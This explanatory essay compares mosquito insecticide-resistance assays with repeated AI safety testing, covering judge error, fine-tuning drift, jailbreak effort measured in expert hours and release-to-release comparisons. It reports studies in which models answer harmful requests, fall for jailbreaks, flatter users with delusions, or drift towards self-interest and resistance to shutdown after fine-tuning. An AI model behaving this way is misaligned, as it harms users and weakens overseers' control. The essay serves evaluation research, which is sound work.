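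The same goes for the other settings, including the limit on the length of answers and what the tester does when no answer arrives. Mosquito researchers have often neglected such records. Nearly 45% of the publications that Praulins and colleagues reviewed did not say where the treated paper came from. Small departures from protocol can change the results. *Temperature, mosquito feeding status and mosquito density influence the measured bio-efficacy* found that mortality in cone tests changed with even slight changes in temperature and when each cone held more or fewer than five mosquitoes.

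### Deciding what counts as harmful help

Even WHO's definition of death leaves some doubtful cases, because mosquitoes often survive a pyrethroid but lose several legs. Praulins and colleagues describe one team that counted survivors with three legs or fewer as dead, assuming they would not last in the wild. Another team later found that losing legs did not significantly reduce mosquitoes' success at feeding on blood or laying eggs. Praulins and colleagues therefore advise counting mosquitoes as survivors even if they have lost legs.

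An answer that describes a dangerous process but leaves out the quantities is a similar case. One tester may score it as blocked and another as a leak. Either rule can work for detecting drift, as long as the tester writes it down beforehand and applies it in every round.

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so testers usually have another language model, called a judge, score them. *Noisy but Valid* gives an equation for the effect of the judge's mistakes. Let h be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true leak rate is L, the share of all answers flagged is

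J = f + (h − f)L,

and solving for L gives

L = (J − f) / (h − f).

If the judge misses nothing, h is 1 and the second equation has the same form as Abbott's formula, with the judge's false alarm rate in place of the death rate in the control group.

False alarms matter most when leaks are rare. Suppose the true leak rate is 0.5%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 1.4% of all answers, nearly three times the true rate, and about 70% of those flags will be mistakes.

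The correction needs good estimates of h and f. *Noisy but Valid* estimates them from a small set of answers labelled by people, then applies the judge to a much larger set. The method certifies a system only if the flagged share falls below a limit, which is stricter when there are fewer human labels. This controls the risk of certifying a bad system, at least approximately. The paper also compares the method with using the human labels alone. By the paper's formula, when leaks are rare, adding the judge helps only if it is very accurate. Suppose the tester wants to show that a system with a true leak rate of 1% is below 2%. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers then helps only if it wrongly flags less than about 0.45% of harmless ones.

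The paper's synthetic example uses a tolerance of 25%, which is far too high for a safeguard. The paper warns that its approximations may fail for rare events, and that people often disagree about what is safe, so their labels contain errors too. For rare leaks, it would probably be better for people to read every flagged answer, which is about 14 in 1,000 in the example above. They would also have to check some unflagged answers. To estimate h, they would need answers known to be harmful, for instance from deliberately weakened versions.

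Kaplan argues that comparisons over time are easier, because a judge that makes the same mistakes about both versions will not create a false difference. The equation supports this in part. When the tester subtracts one flagged share from the other, f cancels, but the true difference is multiplied by h − f. One of Kaplan's classifiers recognised only 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice and never flagged a correct one, so it would show a true rise of 10 points as 7.7. The error rates must also stay the same. If the new version gives harmful answers in a vaguer style that the judge misses more often, its score will improve even if it gives harmful answers just as often. The tester should therefore keep the judge unchanged and save every answer, so that if the judge has to be replaced, the new one can score the old answers too.

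### Drift in known amounts

Kaplan's October 2026 study combined several of these controls. It tested two freely downloadable models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Besides the 35 harmful requests already described, Kaplan used two sets of 30 questions, with each question worded in six ways. The first set, about self-interest, tested whether a model would decline resources or powers that its task did not require. The second tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified.

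On self-interest, two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed.

Kaplan then created drift on purpose by training each model further on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all, and the rest were correct. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Kaplan compared each version with the one further trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of further training itself. This resembles testing mosquitoes at a series of known insecticide concentrations, and it shows how much harmful material is needed before the test detects a change.

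Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The classifier that scored them accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and when it rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would. That holds for random scoring errors, but rescoring doesn't reveal mistakes that the classifier repeats. Kaplan checked accuracy separately, and the classifier agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 replies to harmful requests. Messing found that the choice of judge was a large source of error, which is compatible with Kaplan's finding because Messing compared different judges.

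The test could reliably detect a drift in self-interest of about 3 points or more for Qwen with reasoning on. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, the minimum was about 6.5 to 11 points, because the answers varied more.

The main finding is about the reasoning setting. The table shows how far each version's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest fell below that of the version trained on correct advice, in percentage points.

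| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as that share rose, and was 30 points worse at 75%. Measurements of the model's internal activity changed along with the answers it gave without reasoning.

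Refusals of harmful requests followed a similar pattern. With reasoning off, the Qwen version trained only on correct medical advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original model. With reasoning on, the drop was smaller and within the noise, as described above. Kaplan had not planned this comparison and treats it as exploratory, but it is the most directly relevant to safeguards. A company could fine-tune a model on sound material, test it with reasoning on, see no clear change, and then switch reasoning off to save money.

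In a separate run at the 75% level, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) hid most of the drift, lowering the measured figure from 21 points to 5. The model did not seem to be using the reasoning to disguise bad intentions, because less than 2% of replies had unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer. Kaplan suggests that the new training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots seemed to hide some of the drift too, which fits the first explanation better, but that result is uncertain.

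A tester using a fixed set of requests should run every round with reasoning both on and off wherever users or business customers can choose, and report the two results separately, because averaging them would hide the difference.

The study has important limits. Both models are small, with 8 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while leading commercial systems are far larger and have filters around them. Kaplan induced all the drift by fine-tuning and did not test any company's own updates. Most levels of harmful training had only one run. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer and asked again, which probably hid some drift. The questions looked like test questions, and the study did not examine a model that deliberately behaves better when it recognises a test. Kaplan thinks the most pressing open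 question is whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models.

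## Measuring how strong resistance is

Mosquitoes that survive WHO's standard dose can differ widely in how resistant they are. Some may still die on a bed net, while others might survive a dose a hundred times as high. Similarly, a block rate doesn't show whether a determined user would need ten minutes or ten weeks to get past the safeguards.

### The resistance ratio

The usual measure of strength is the resistance ratio, the LC50 of a field population divided by the LC50 of a susceptible reference strain. If half the field mosquitoes die at 10 micrograms per bottle and half the reference strain die at 1, the ratio is 10. The tester needs a full mortality curve for each group to find the ratio.

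Burgess, King and Geden (2020) explain in *Oral and Topical Insecticide Response Bioassays and Associated Statistical Analyses* why testers use the middle of the curve. Mortality changes fastest there and the confidence interval is narrowest, so the tester needs fewer insects. But the ratio at the middle can understate how resistant the most resistant mosquitoes are. Suppose the reference strain's curve has a steepness b of 5 and the curve of a more varied field population has a steepness of 2.5. If the ratio of their LC50s is 10, the ratio of their LC99.9s is about 41.

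Published cut-offs for the resistance ratio differ. *Expression of pyrethroid metabolizing P450 enzymes characterizes highly resistant Anopheles vector species* (Matowo, Weetman and colleagues, 2022) counts any ratio above 2 as resistance. WHO's 2016 guidance on *Aedes* larvae classed a population as susceptible below 5, moderately resistant from 5 to 10, and highly resistant above 10. A population with a ratio of 4 is therefore resistant by the first rule and susceptible by the second. A cut-off of 2 is also low because reference strains can themselves differ by more than that. Corbel and colleagues found an almost fivefold gap between two tiger mosquito colonies.

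### Five and ten times the dose

WHO's tests at higher concentrations need fewer mosquitoes than a full dose-response curve. Once testers have confirmed resistance, they expose new mosquitoes from the same population to five times the discriminating concentration. If at least 98% die, the resistance is of low intensity. If fewer die, the testers try ten times the discriminating concentration, where mortality of at least 98% means moderate intensity and anything less means high intensity.

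The probit model shows how these verdicts relate to the resistance ratio. Suppose a susceptible strain has an LC50 of 1 microgram per bottle and a steepness of 5 for each tenfold change in concentration. Its LC99.9 is then 4.15 micrograms, and the discriminating concentration, at twice that, is 8.3. If every mosquito in a population becomes R times as tolerant, the curve keeps its shape and shifts, and mortality at concentration x is

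P(x) = Φ(5 log₁₀(x / R)).

| Resistance ratio | Mortality at the standard dose | At 5 times | At 10 times | WHO's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | not needed | not needed | Susceptible |
| 5 | 86% | over 99.9% | not needed | Low intensity |
| 10 | 34% | 99.9% | not needed | Low intensity |
| 20 | 3% | 94% | 99.9% | Moderate intensity |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 34% | 86% | High intensity |
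| 100 | under 0.1% | 3% | 34% | High intensity |

The single dose misses small shifts, because mosquitoes can become about 3.2 times as tolerant before their true mortality falls to 98%. The single dose also can't separate large shifts. When mosquitoes are more than about 24 times as tolerant, fewer than one in 100 dies, and 50 times as tolerant looks the same as 500 times. The two higher doses extend the range, but in this example all mosquitoes more than about 32 times as tolerant still fall into the same high-intensity category.

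The table assumes that all the mosquitoes have changed equally, which is rarely true. In *When a discriminating dose assay is not enough*, Bagi, Grisales and colleagues (2015) compare two imaginary sites. The standard dose kills 50% of the mosquitoes at the first site and 85% at the second, but the second could still have the bigger problem. If the survivors at the first site are only weakly resistant, they will die on a treated surface in someone's house, whereas the 15% that survive at the second may be able to rest on a treated net for a long time.

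Suppose 85% of a population is fully susceptible and 15% has a resistance ratio of 100. Mortality at the standard dose is 85%, about the same as for a population in which every mosquito has a ratio of 5. At ten times the dose, only 90% of the mixed population dies, so WHO would classify its resistance as high intensity, but the uniform population's as low. The mixed population's overall resistance ratio is only 1.1, because half the mosquitoes still die at almost the same concentration as in a fully susceptible population. A tester who wants to find a small, very resistant minority should therefore use the high doses and not the LC50.

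The 5 and 10 times tests are still in use. *Integrated Plan of Insecticide Resistance Surveillance in Mosquito Vectors in France* (Devillers, David and colleagues, 2023) recommends them for adult mosquitoes and the resistance ratio for larvae. It notes that WHO had not validated the higher doses for the newer insecticides that testers apply to bottles. Paper may not hold enough of some older insecticides for the higher doses.

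### Similar mortality, different strength

Bagi's team compared several ways to measure how strongly mosquitoes resist permethrin. They tested two laboratory colonies, Tororo from Uganda and Tiassalé from Côte d'Ivoire, and wild mosquitoes raised from larvae collected at Tiefora in Burkina Faso. They used the susceptible Kisumu strain as the reference. In one test, they varied the concentration. In another, they kept WHO's standard paper and varied the exposure from five minutes to 20 hours to find the time that kills half the mosquitoes. They also tried a quick kit from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), with bottles at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the CDC's standard dose.

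| Measure | Tororo | Tiefora | Tiassalé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality at WHO's standard dose | under 40% | under 40% | 3.5% |
| Resistance ratio by concentration | 54 | 115 | 156 |
| Resistance ratio by exposure time | 6.6 | 12.4 | 175 |
| Highest CDC dose resisted, by collapse after 30 minutes | 1 times | 1 times | 2 times |
| Highest CDC dose resisted, by death after 24 hours | 5 times | 2 times | 5 times |

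The standard dose did not distinguish the Tororo mosquitoes from the Tiefora ones, but Tiefora's LC50 was about twice as high. This difference seems to affect how well nets work. A new PermaNet 2.0 net killed under 10% of the Tiefora and Tiassalé mosquitoes and more of the Tororo ones, although it fell short of WHO's 80% standard against all three.

The size of each ratio is much less certain than the ranking. For Tororo and Tiefora, the ratios by concentration are eight to nine times those by exposure time. This may be partly because the LC50 of the reference strain, Kisumu, is uncertain. Even the lowest concentration killed a third of the Kisumu mosquitoes, so the team had to estimate the LC50 from the upper part of the curve, and its confidence interval ran from 0.058 to 0.34 micrograms per millilitre. Given that range alone, the ratio for Tororo could be anywhere from 37 to 216. This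 uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between Tororo and Tiefora because both ratios have the same denominator.

The CDC kit even reversed the order, with Tororo more resistant than Tiefora when judged by deaths after 24 hours. The results also depended on when the tester checked the mosquitoes, since some collapse during the exposure and recover later. Bagi and colleagues suggest that these mosquitoes break the insecticide down quickly enough to survive once the exposure ends. So a resistance ratio means little unless the reader knows the method used, and a programme that changes its method can't compare the new ratios with the old ones.

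### The Kou valley

Resistance can become much stronger while the standard test shows no change. *Increased Pyrethroid Resistance in Malaria Vectors and Decreased Bed Net Effectiveness* (Toé, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reports such a case in the Kou valley, a rice-growing area in south-western Burkina Faso. From 2011 to 2013, the standard doses of two pyrethroids killed between 1% and 6% of the local *Anopheles gambiae*, with no significant difference between years. Anyone with only these figures would have concluded that resistance was widespread and stable.

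The team also measured how long mosquitoes had to stay on the treated paper for half of them to die. This took 1 hour 38 minutes in July 2011 and 4 hours 14 minutes in October. By June 2012, ten hours of exposure killed only 26%, and the estimated time to kill half, from the fitted curve, was about 22 hours. The Kisumu strain took under two minutes, which gives resistance ratios of 54, 141 and 730 for the three dates.

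Bagi and colleagues summarise this as a tenfold rise in one year. The later figure is an extrapolation, with a confidence interval from 14 to 34 hours, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 8-fold to 22-fold. The increase between July and October 2011 is more certain, because both figures fell within the range of exposure times tested. Even that increase may be partly seasonal, since resistance in 2013 was almost twice as strong in July as in October.

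By then the mosquitoes were surviving past the end of the timed test, so the team switched to bottles with different concentrations. The ratios for 2013 were 1,847 in July and 1,026 in October. The change of method could account for the whole difference from the 2012 results, so these ratios are not good evidence that resistance had more than doubled since then. Bagi's two weaker populations had ratios eight to nine times as high when measured by concentration as when measured by time.

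Mortality stayed flat because it was already close to zero. In the worked example, a ratio of 20 leaves 3% mortality, so any further rise in the ratio barely changes the result. Once a test reaches that point, repeating it every year gives almost no information about how strong resistance is.

### A graded dose for safeguards

A tester can't raise the concentration of a safeguard, but can vary how hard someone tries to get past it. The tester could measure that effort in hours of expert work, number of attempts, or cost. The comparison with insecticides is then reversed, because the attacker's effort corresponds to the insecticide and the safeguard to the resistant mosquito. Needing more effort to get past the safeguard is therefore a good result, whereas a higher resistance ratio is a bad one for a health service.

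Attempts are the easiest to count. The tester sends each harmful request up to 100 times and records how many requests have leaked at least once after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Repeated attempts can reveal differences that a single attempt can't. Suppose that in one system every request has a 1% chance of leaking on each attempt. In another, 90 of 100 requests never leak and the other ten leak 10% of the time. Both systems have a block rate of 99%, but after 100 independent attempts, about 63% of the requests have leaked in the first and about 10% in the second. The systems are like Bagi's two sites, with the weakness spread evenly in one and concentrated in the other. The repair differs too, because the company with ten leaking requests can look for what they have in common.

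However, simply repeating requests doesn't reproduce what a skilled attacker does, which is to learn from each refusal and change approach. The number of hours an expert needs to get past a safeguard includes that learning, and it resembles the timed exposures in the Kou valley. But unlike insecticide exposure, knowledge spreads. After an expert has spent seven hours finding a way past a safeguard, the next person may need only a few minutes to copy it. The hours therefore measure how hard a weakness is to discover, not how long the safeguard keeps working after someone discovers it.

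Cost can combine working time, computing, accounts and purchased tools in a single figure. It is also the measure closest to what an attacker has to decide. But prices change for unrelated reasons. If computing gets cheaper, the cost of an attack can fall even though the safeguard has not changed.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurements are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing. Experts at this government body posed as attackers and looked for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for a range of harmful requests. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert defeated the earlier system's safeguards in about 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the later system's safeguards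 took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a method that nobody had published.

The comparison resembles a resistance ratio of 40, with the earlier system as the reference strain. But it uses only one measured time for each system, while even a small mosquito test uses dozens of insects. Luck could explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it. The institute did not name the systems, so outsiders can't tell whether a company strengthened its own safeguards or the later system came from a more careful developer.

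Other results in the report show that one figure reveals little about AI systems as a whole. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and simple, widely available methods still worked on some recent ones. Safeguards were usually much weaker outside biological misuse, even within the same system, and systems answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Attack times were very short for models that anyone can download, since users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the filters. A figure for safeguard strength therefore needs the same labels as a block rate: the version, access route and subject.

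The UK AI Security Institute had not published a second edition by late October 2026. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, hours of human work are no longer a good measure of effort, and the tester also has to count attempts or computing costs.

### Whose hours?

The effort measured depends on who develops the attack and with what tools. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. If so, seven hours is a cautious estimate of how long the safeguards would delay a novice, but perhaps not of how long they would delay a well-funded team with better tools.

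The measured time can also change from one test to the next even if the safeguards have not. Experts who come back a year later will be faster because they know the system, and new experts may be more or less skilled than the old ones.

Testing a reference version alongside the current one solves this problem too. Suppose experts needed 20 hours to defeat a system last year. This year, equally skilled newcomers with better tools need 5 hours for that version and 10 hours for its successor. Comparing the two versions this year shows that the safeguards have become twice as strong, and comparing the old version's times across the two years shows that the attackers' tools have improved fourfold. A tester who compared only last year's 20 hours with this year's 10 would report that the safeguards had become half as strong. The drop from 20 hours to 10 still matters, because an attacker can now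 get past the company's safeguards in half the time needed a year ago.

Some attempts will not succeed in the time available. The tester should then report a lower bound, such as "more than 40 hours", rather than extrapolate from the few that succeeded. Toé's team had to extrapolate because most of their mosquitoes survived ten hours of exposure, which is why their estimate of 22 hours is so uncertain. Leaving out the failures would be even worse, because the average would then include only the attacks that succeeded in time.

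### Does strength predict failure?

WHO's intensity tests are meant to show where insecticides will fail in practice. In its 2016 procedures, WHO warned that failure is likely once resistance is confirmed at five times the standard test dose, and especially at ten times. But it acknowledged that these higher doses do not match the amounts that health services apply to walls and nets. It found limited evidence that strong resistance can make wall spraying fail, and no conclusive evidence that such resistance had made nets fail to control malaria.

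Tests do show that nets have become less effective at killing mosquitoes. In the Kou valley, Toé and colleagues tested six types of net, using both new nets and nets that families had used for about two years. On average, every type killed fewer than half of the local mosquitoes. Resistance was only part of the cause, because used nets of three types also failed WHO's standard against the susceptible Kisumu strain, and one brand carried almost no insecticide even when new.

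*Field efficacy of a new mosaic long-lasting mosquito net* compares results for PermaNet 3.0 at sites with and without a common resistance mutation. Heavily washed nets gave sleepers 88% protection in Malanville but only 24% in the Kou valley, where the mutation was common.

The sites also differ in other ways, but a site with a different, enzyme-based type of resistance was in between, at 64%.

A net still keeps mosquitoes away from the sleeper even if it kills none of them, so weaker nets may not mean more malaria. In 2016 Thomas Churcher and colleagues combined many standard resistance tests with trials in experimental huts, where volunteers sleep under nets and researchers collect the mosquitoes that enter. They found that new nets kept protecting the people under them until resistance was high. But their model of malaria transmission predicted more cases even at low resistance, because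 surviving mosquitoes go on to bite others.

A WHO-coordinated study in Benin, Cameroon, India, Kenya and Sudan did not find this effect. The researchers followed about 40,000 children, and those who slept under nets had malaria nearly 40% less often than those who didn't. Places with more resistance had no more malaria than places with less. This doesn't prove that resistance is harmless, because the study was observational and measured resistance with the standard dose, which can't distinguish strong resistance from very strong resistance.

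A randomised trial in the Muleba district of Tanzania gives clearer evidence that resistance affects malaria. Some villages received ordinary permethrin nets, and others received nets with the same amount of permethrin plus piperonyl butoxide (PBO), which blocks the enzymes mosquitoes use to break down pyrethroids such as permethrin. Matowo and colleagues recount that malaria transmission was much lower with the PBO nets. PBO partly undoes resistance, so adding it should not have helped if resistance made no difference to malaria.

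The same trial shows how poorly a single-dose test can inform a decision. After the trial, WHO advised countries to consider PBO nets where the standard dose kills between 10% and 80% of mosquitoes. In Muleba, only one of ten pyrethroid tests before the trial had shown mortality above 10%, so most results would have fallen outside WHO's range. Matowo's team found that resistance there was strong and very common but not extreme, and they call for revising the guidelines. A test of resistance strength would probably have been a better guide.

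### From hours to harm

Bagi and colleagues note that farm researchers often divide a pest's LC50 by the dose farmers spray, rather than by the LC50 of a laboratory strain. This ratio shows more directly whether spraying will work. It would likewise help to divide the effort needed to get past a safeguard by the effort an attacker is willing to make. Even a 40-fold increase in the effort needed won't stop an attacker who is willing to put in that much.

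*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make that comparison. Specialists first write a set of requests that represents the steps towards a serious harm. Hired testers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of requests each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent. If the safeguards would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time it would take to get another.

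The developer then estimates the risk in three situations: without the AI system, with the system but no safeguards, and with both. Each estimate combines two curves. One gives a novice's chance of succeeding after a given number of hours, and the other gives how many hours novices are willing to spend. The system shortens the work, while the safeguards lengthen it again. The risk added by the system is the estimate with safeguards minus the estimate without any AI.

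A simplified example with invented figures shows why the absolute number of hours matters. Suppose a harmful project takes 500 hours without AI, and ten people a year would spend that long on it. An AI system without safeguards cuts the work to 200 hours, and 100 people a year would spend that long. Assume that everyone who puts in the hours is equally likely to succeed, and that the number of people willing to do the work falls as a power of the hours required.

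| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Total hours | People who would still try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 100 |
| 7 hours | 207 | 92 |
| 70 hours | 270 | 47 |
| 150 hours | 350 | 25 |

Raising the time needed to break a safeguard from ten minutes to seven hours is a 40-fold improvement, but it deters only about eight people in 100. If novices need ten times as long as experts, the same safeguard deters more than half. The estimate of risk therefore depends heavily on how much longer novices take than experts, which the institute's figures do not measure. If one person publishes a working method, the time everyone else needs drops to near the values at the top of the table.

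Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, so their method has not yet been shown to predict real misuse. Many of its inputs are expert judgements about people who have good reason to hide their plans. It also assumes that the requests are representative, that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the testers are on average more competent than the novices and just as well equipped and motivated. Malaria researchers can check their predictions against counts of infected children, but there is no such count for rare, catastrophic misuse. The method's main use may be to show which assumptions a claim of safety depends on.

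### The same leak rate on a more capable model

The harm from leaks depends on the number of harmful requests, the share that leak, and how much each leaked answer helps. A fixed set measures only the leak rate. If leaked answers become more useful, the harm grows even when the leak rate stays at 1%.

Models' answers have become more useful. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions, models scored below experts with doctorates in 2022 and far above them by 2025. In another of the institute's studies, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The institute also found almost no correlation between how capable models were and how well they withstood attacks.

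Measures of effort also have to account for more capable models. In the invented example, safeguards that take an attacker 150 hours to defeat lengthen a 200-hour project to 350 hours. If a successor model cuts the project to 50 hours, its safeguards must take 300 hours to defeat to have the same effect. If they still took 150 hours, a tester could correctly report no change, but the whole project would take only 200 hours, the same as with the older model and no safeguards.

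Scoring can also hide the change. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. As the model improves, a score of 1 means a more dangerous answer. The tester should therefore also grade answers against a standard that stays the same across models, such as how far an answer would get a novice with a particular task.

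If each leaked answer becomes ten times as harmful, a leak rate of 1% has to fall to 0.1% to keep the expected harm the same, and the tester needs about ten times as many requests to show that it has fallen that far.

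## What repeated tests of AI models have found

Several groups have sent the same requests to AI systems on different dates, and some of the changes they found are too large to be due to chance. But most of these tests compare one release with its successor, and customers usually know when they switch to a new release. Few groups have tested the same product or model name twice, which is necessary to detect drift in a deployed service.

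### March and June 2023

In the best-known early test, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. They sent each version 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June.

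GPT-4's fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where the 5 questions it answered in June were all different from the 21 in March, the p-value is about 0.0025. For GPT-3.5, the p-value is between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many questions the model answered both times, so the apparent decline is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues also combined each question with a popular jailbreak. GPT-4 then answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times.

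GPT-4 had probably become more reluctant in general, not just better at recognising harm. The researchers also gave the models 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, and GPT-4 offered an opinion on 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June. These harmless questions happen to serve as a control group. If we count each missing opinion as a block, d′, which measures how well a system separates harmful requests from harmless ones, falls from about 2.8 to 0.9. The exact figures mean little because poll questions are a poor match for the sensitive ones. Still, a tester who had only the sensitive questions would have reported a clear improvement.

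The researchers also used the poll to measure noise. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Most of the 27% was therefore a real difference between the versions. This is the same statistic as the D that Abbas and colleagues later proposed. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

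Two other tasks show how easily the scoring or the choice of questions can determine the result. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers to programming problems ran without editing, compared with 10% in June. The fall came from formatting marks that the June version had started adding around its code. When the researchers removed the marks, the June version scored 70%, 18 points higher than in March.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% with the March 2023 version to 51% with the June version, because the June version called almost every number composite and half of them were. A set of only primes would have shown accuracy falling almost to zero, and a set of only composites would have shown a nearly perfect score in June.

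Testing on two dates also can't show when a change happened, or whether it has since been reversed. *ChatLog* (2023) reports repeated tests of ChatGPT on ordinary language tasks over several months of 2023. Scores mostly moved in steps, one between March and April and another between June and July. The score on an emotion recognition task was 24.9% in June, 28.9% in July and 25.1% in September. Tests in June and September alone would have shown almost no change.

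### Eight releases and 726 requests

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) describes a much larger test. Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 requests, of which 334 concerned illegal activity, 256 unethical behaviour and 136 disinformation. Half the requests combined text with an image, and the other half were their text-only equivalents. The red teamers wrote all the requests to get past safeguards, so they were a harder test than the plainly worded requests in many fixed sets.

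In the first round, the researchers sent every request to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. In the second, they sent the same requests to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. They sent each request as a separate conversation through the companies' programming interfaces and collected 2,904 responses in each round. Raters who did not know which model had produced a response scored its harmfulness from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Seventeen raters in the first round and 12 in the second gave 82,256 ratings in total.

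Ford and colleagues report two measures. The first is the rate of successful attacks, which is the share of requests that produced any harmful content. The second comes from the harm ratings, which they analyzed with a statistical model that allows for some requests being more provocative and some raters being stricter. The estimates can be converted into a multiplier for the odds of a more harmful rating, where 2 means the odds doubled from one release to the next and 0.5 means they halved.

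| Change of release | Successful attacks, with image | Successful attacks, text only | Odds multiplier, with image | Odds multiplier, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Pixtral 12B to Large | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

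Across all requests, the share of attacks that succeeded rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the safest of the four newer models, and Pixtral Large was still the least safe. GPT's rise came from requests with images, on which attacks succeeded much more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o. On text alone, they succeeded somewhat less often.

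The two measures don't always agree. For Claude, the success rate of text-only attacks rose from 12% to 20%, but the multiplier of 1.3 is not distinguishable from no change. Given the standard errors, only multipliers below about 0.6 or above about 1.6 are. The multipliers are also approximate, because the software did not fully converge on a solution.

Some figures in the paper conflict. The main text gives GPT-4o a text-only attack rate of about 4% in the first round, while the appendix gives 30%. With the lower figure, GPT-5 would be 22 points worse than GPT-4o on text instead of 4 points better. The table uses the appendix figures because they match the changes between rounds that Ford and colleagues report.

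The change of raters is a bigger problem. The standard error on the log-odds scale is about 0.06 for comparisons between two models in the same round but about 0.24 for comparisons across rounds, presumably because a different panel rated each round. If the second panel had also received stricter training, every newer model would look worse than it was. Stricter rating can't explain all the changes, because on the same requests with images the odds of a more harmful rating more than tripled for Claude and halved for Pixtral. But it could make any single change look larger or smaller. The researchers could have checked by asking the second panel to rate some of the first round's responses too.

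GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused outright much less often than their predecessors. The rating scale puts refusals and harmless answers in the same lowest category, so fewer refusals alone would not have raised the harm scores. The newer models must have given harmful answers to some requests that the older ones had refused or answered safely.

These results are good evidence that a newer release can be easier to attack than an older one. But each comparison is between two separately named models, so the results don't show drift within a deployed service. Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B also differ in size.

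When a public test set is reused across model releases, developers have time to train on it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in 26 models, identifies the four models released after its queries became public so that readers can treat their scores with more caution.

### One model name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the problem of drift. It reports tests of "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI offered to developers as the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI could switch this name to a new version of the model at any time.

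One study used conversations in which a chatbot might encourage delusions, rather than requests for harmful help. Each of the 14 conversations began with a fixed opening message about a conspiracy theory, a sign of mania or psychosis, or a pseudoscientific idea. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. For the comparison over time, a date-stamped version of GPT-5 scored each reply for four desirable behaviours, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, and four undesirable ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

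SpiralBench, an existing project, ran the conversations in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues ran them again in early October. Weighted by strength, undesirable behaviour was about ten times as common as desirable behaviour in August. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's behaviour stayed about the same between the two tests.

ChatGPT-4o serves as a comparison here, much like a reference strain. If the simulated user or the scoring had changed between August and October, ChatGPT-4o's results would probably have changed too. Fourteen conversations is a very small sample, and only the first message was identical each time, because the simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes. But neither limitation is likely to explain such a large reversal in one model and almost no change in the other.

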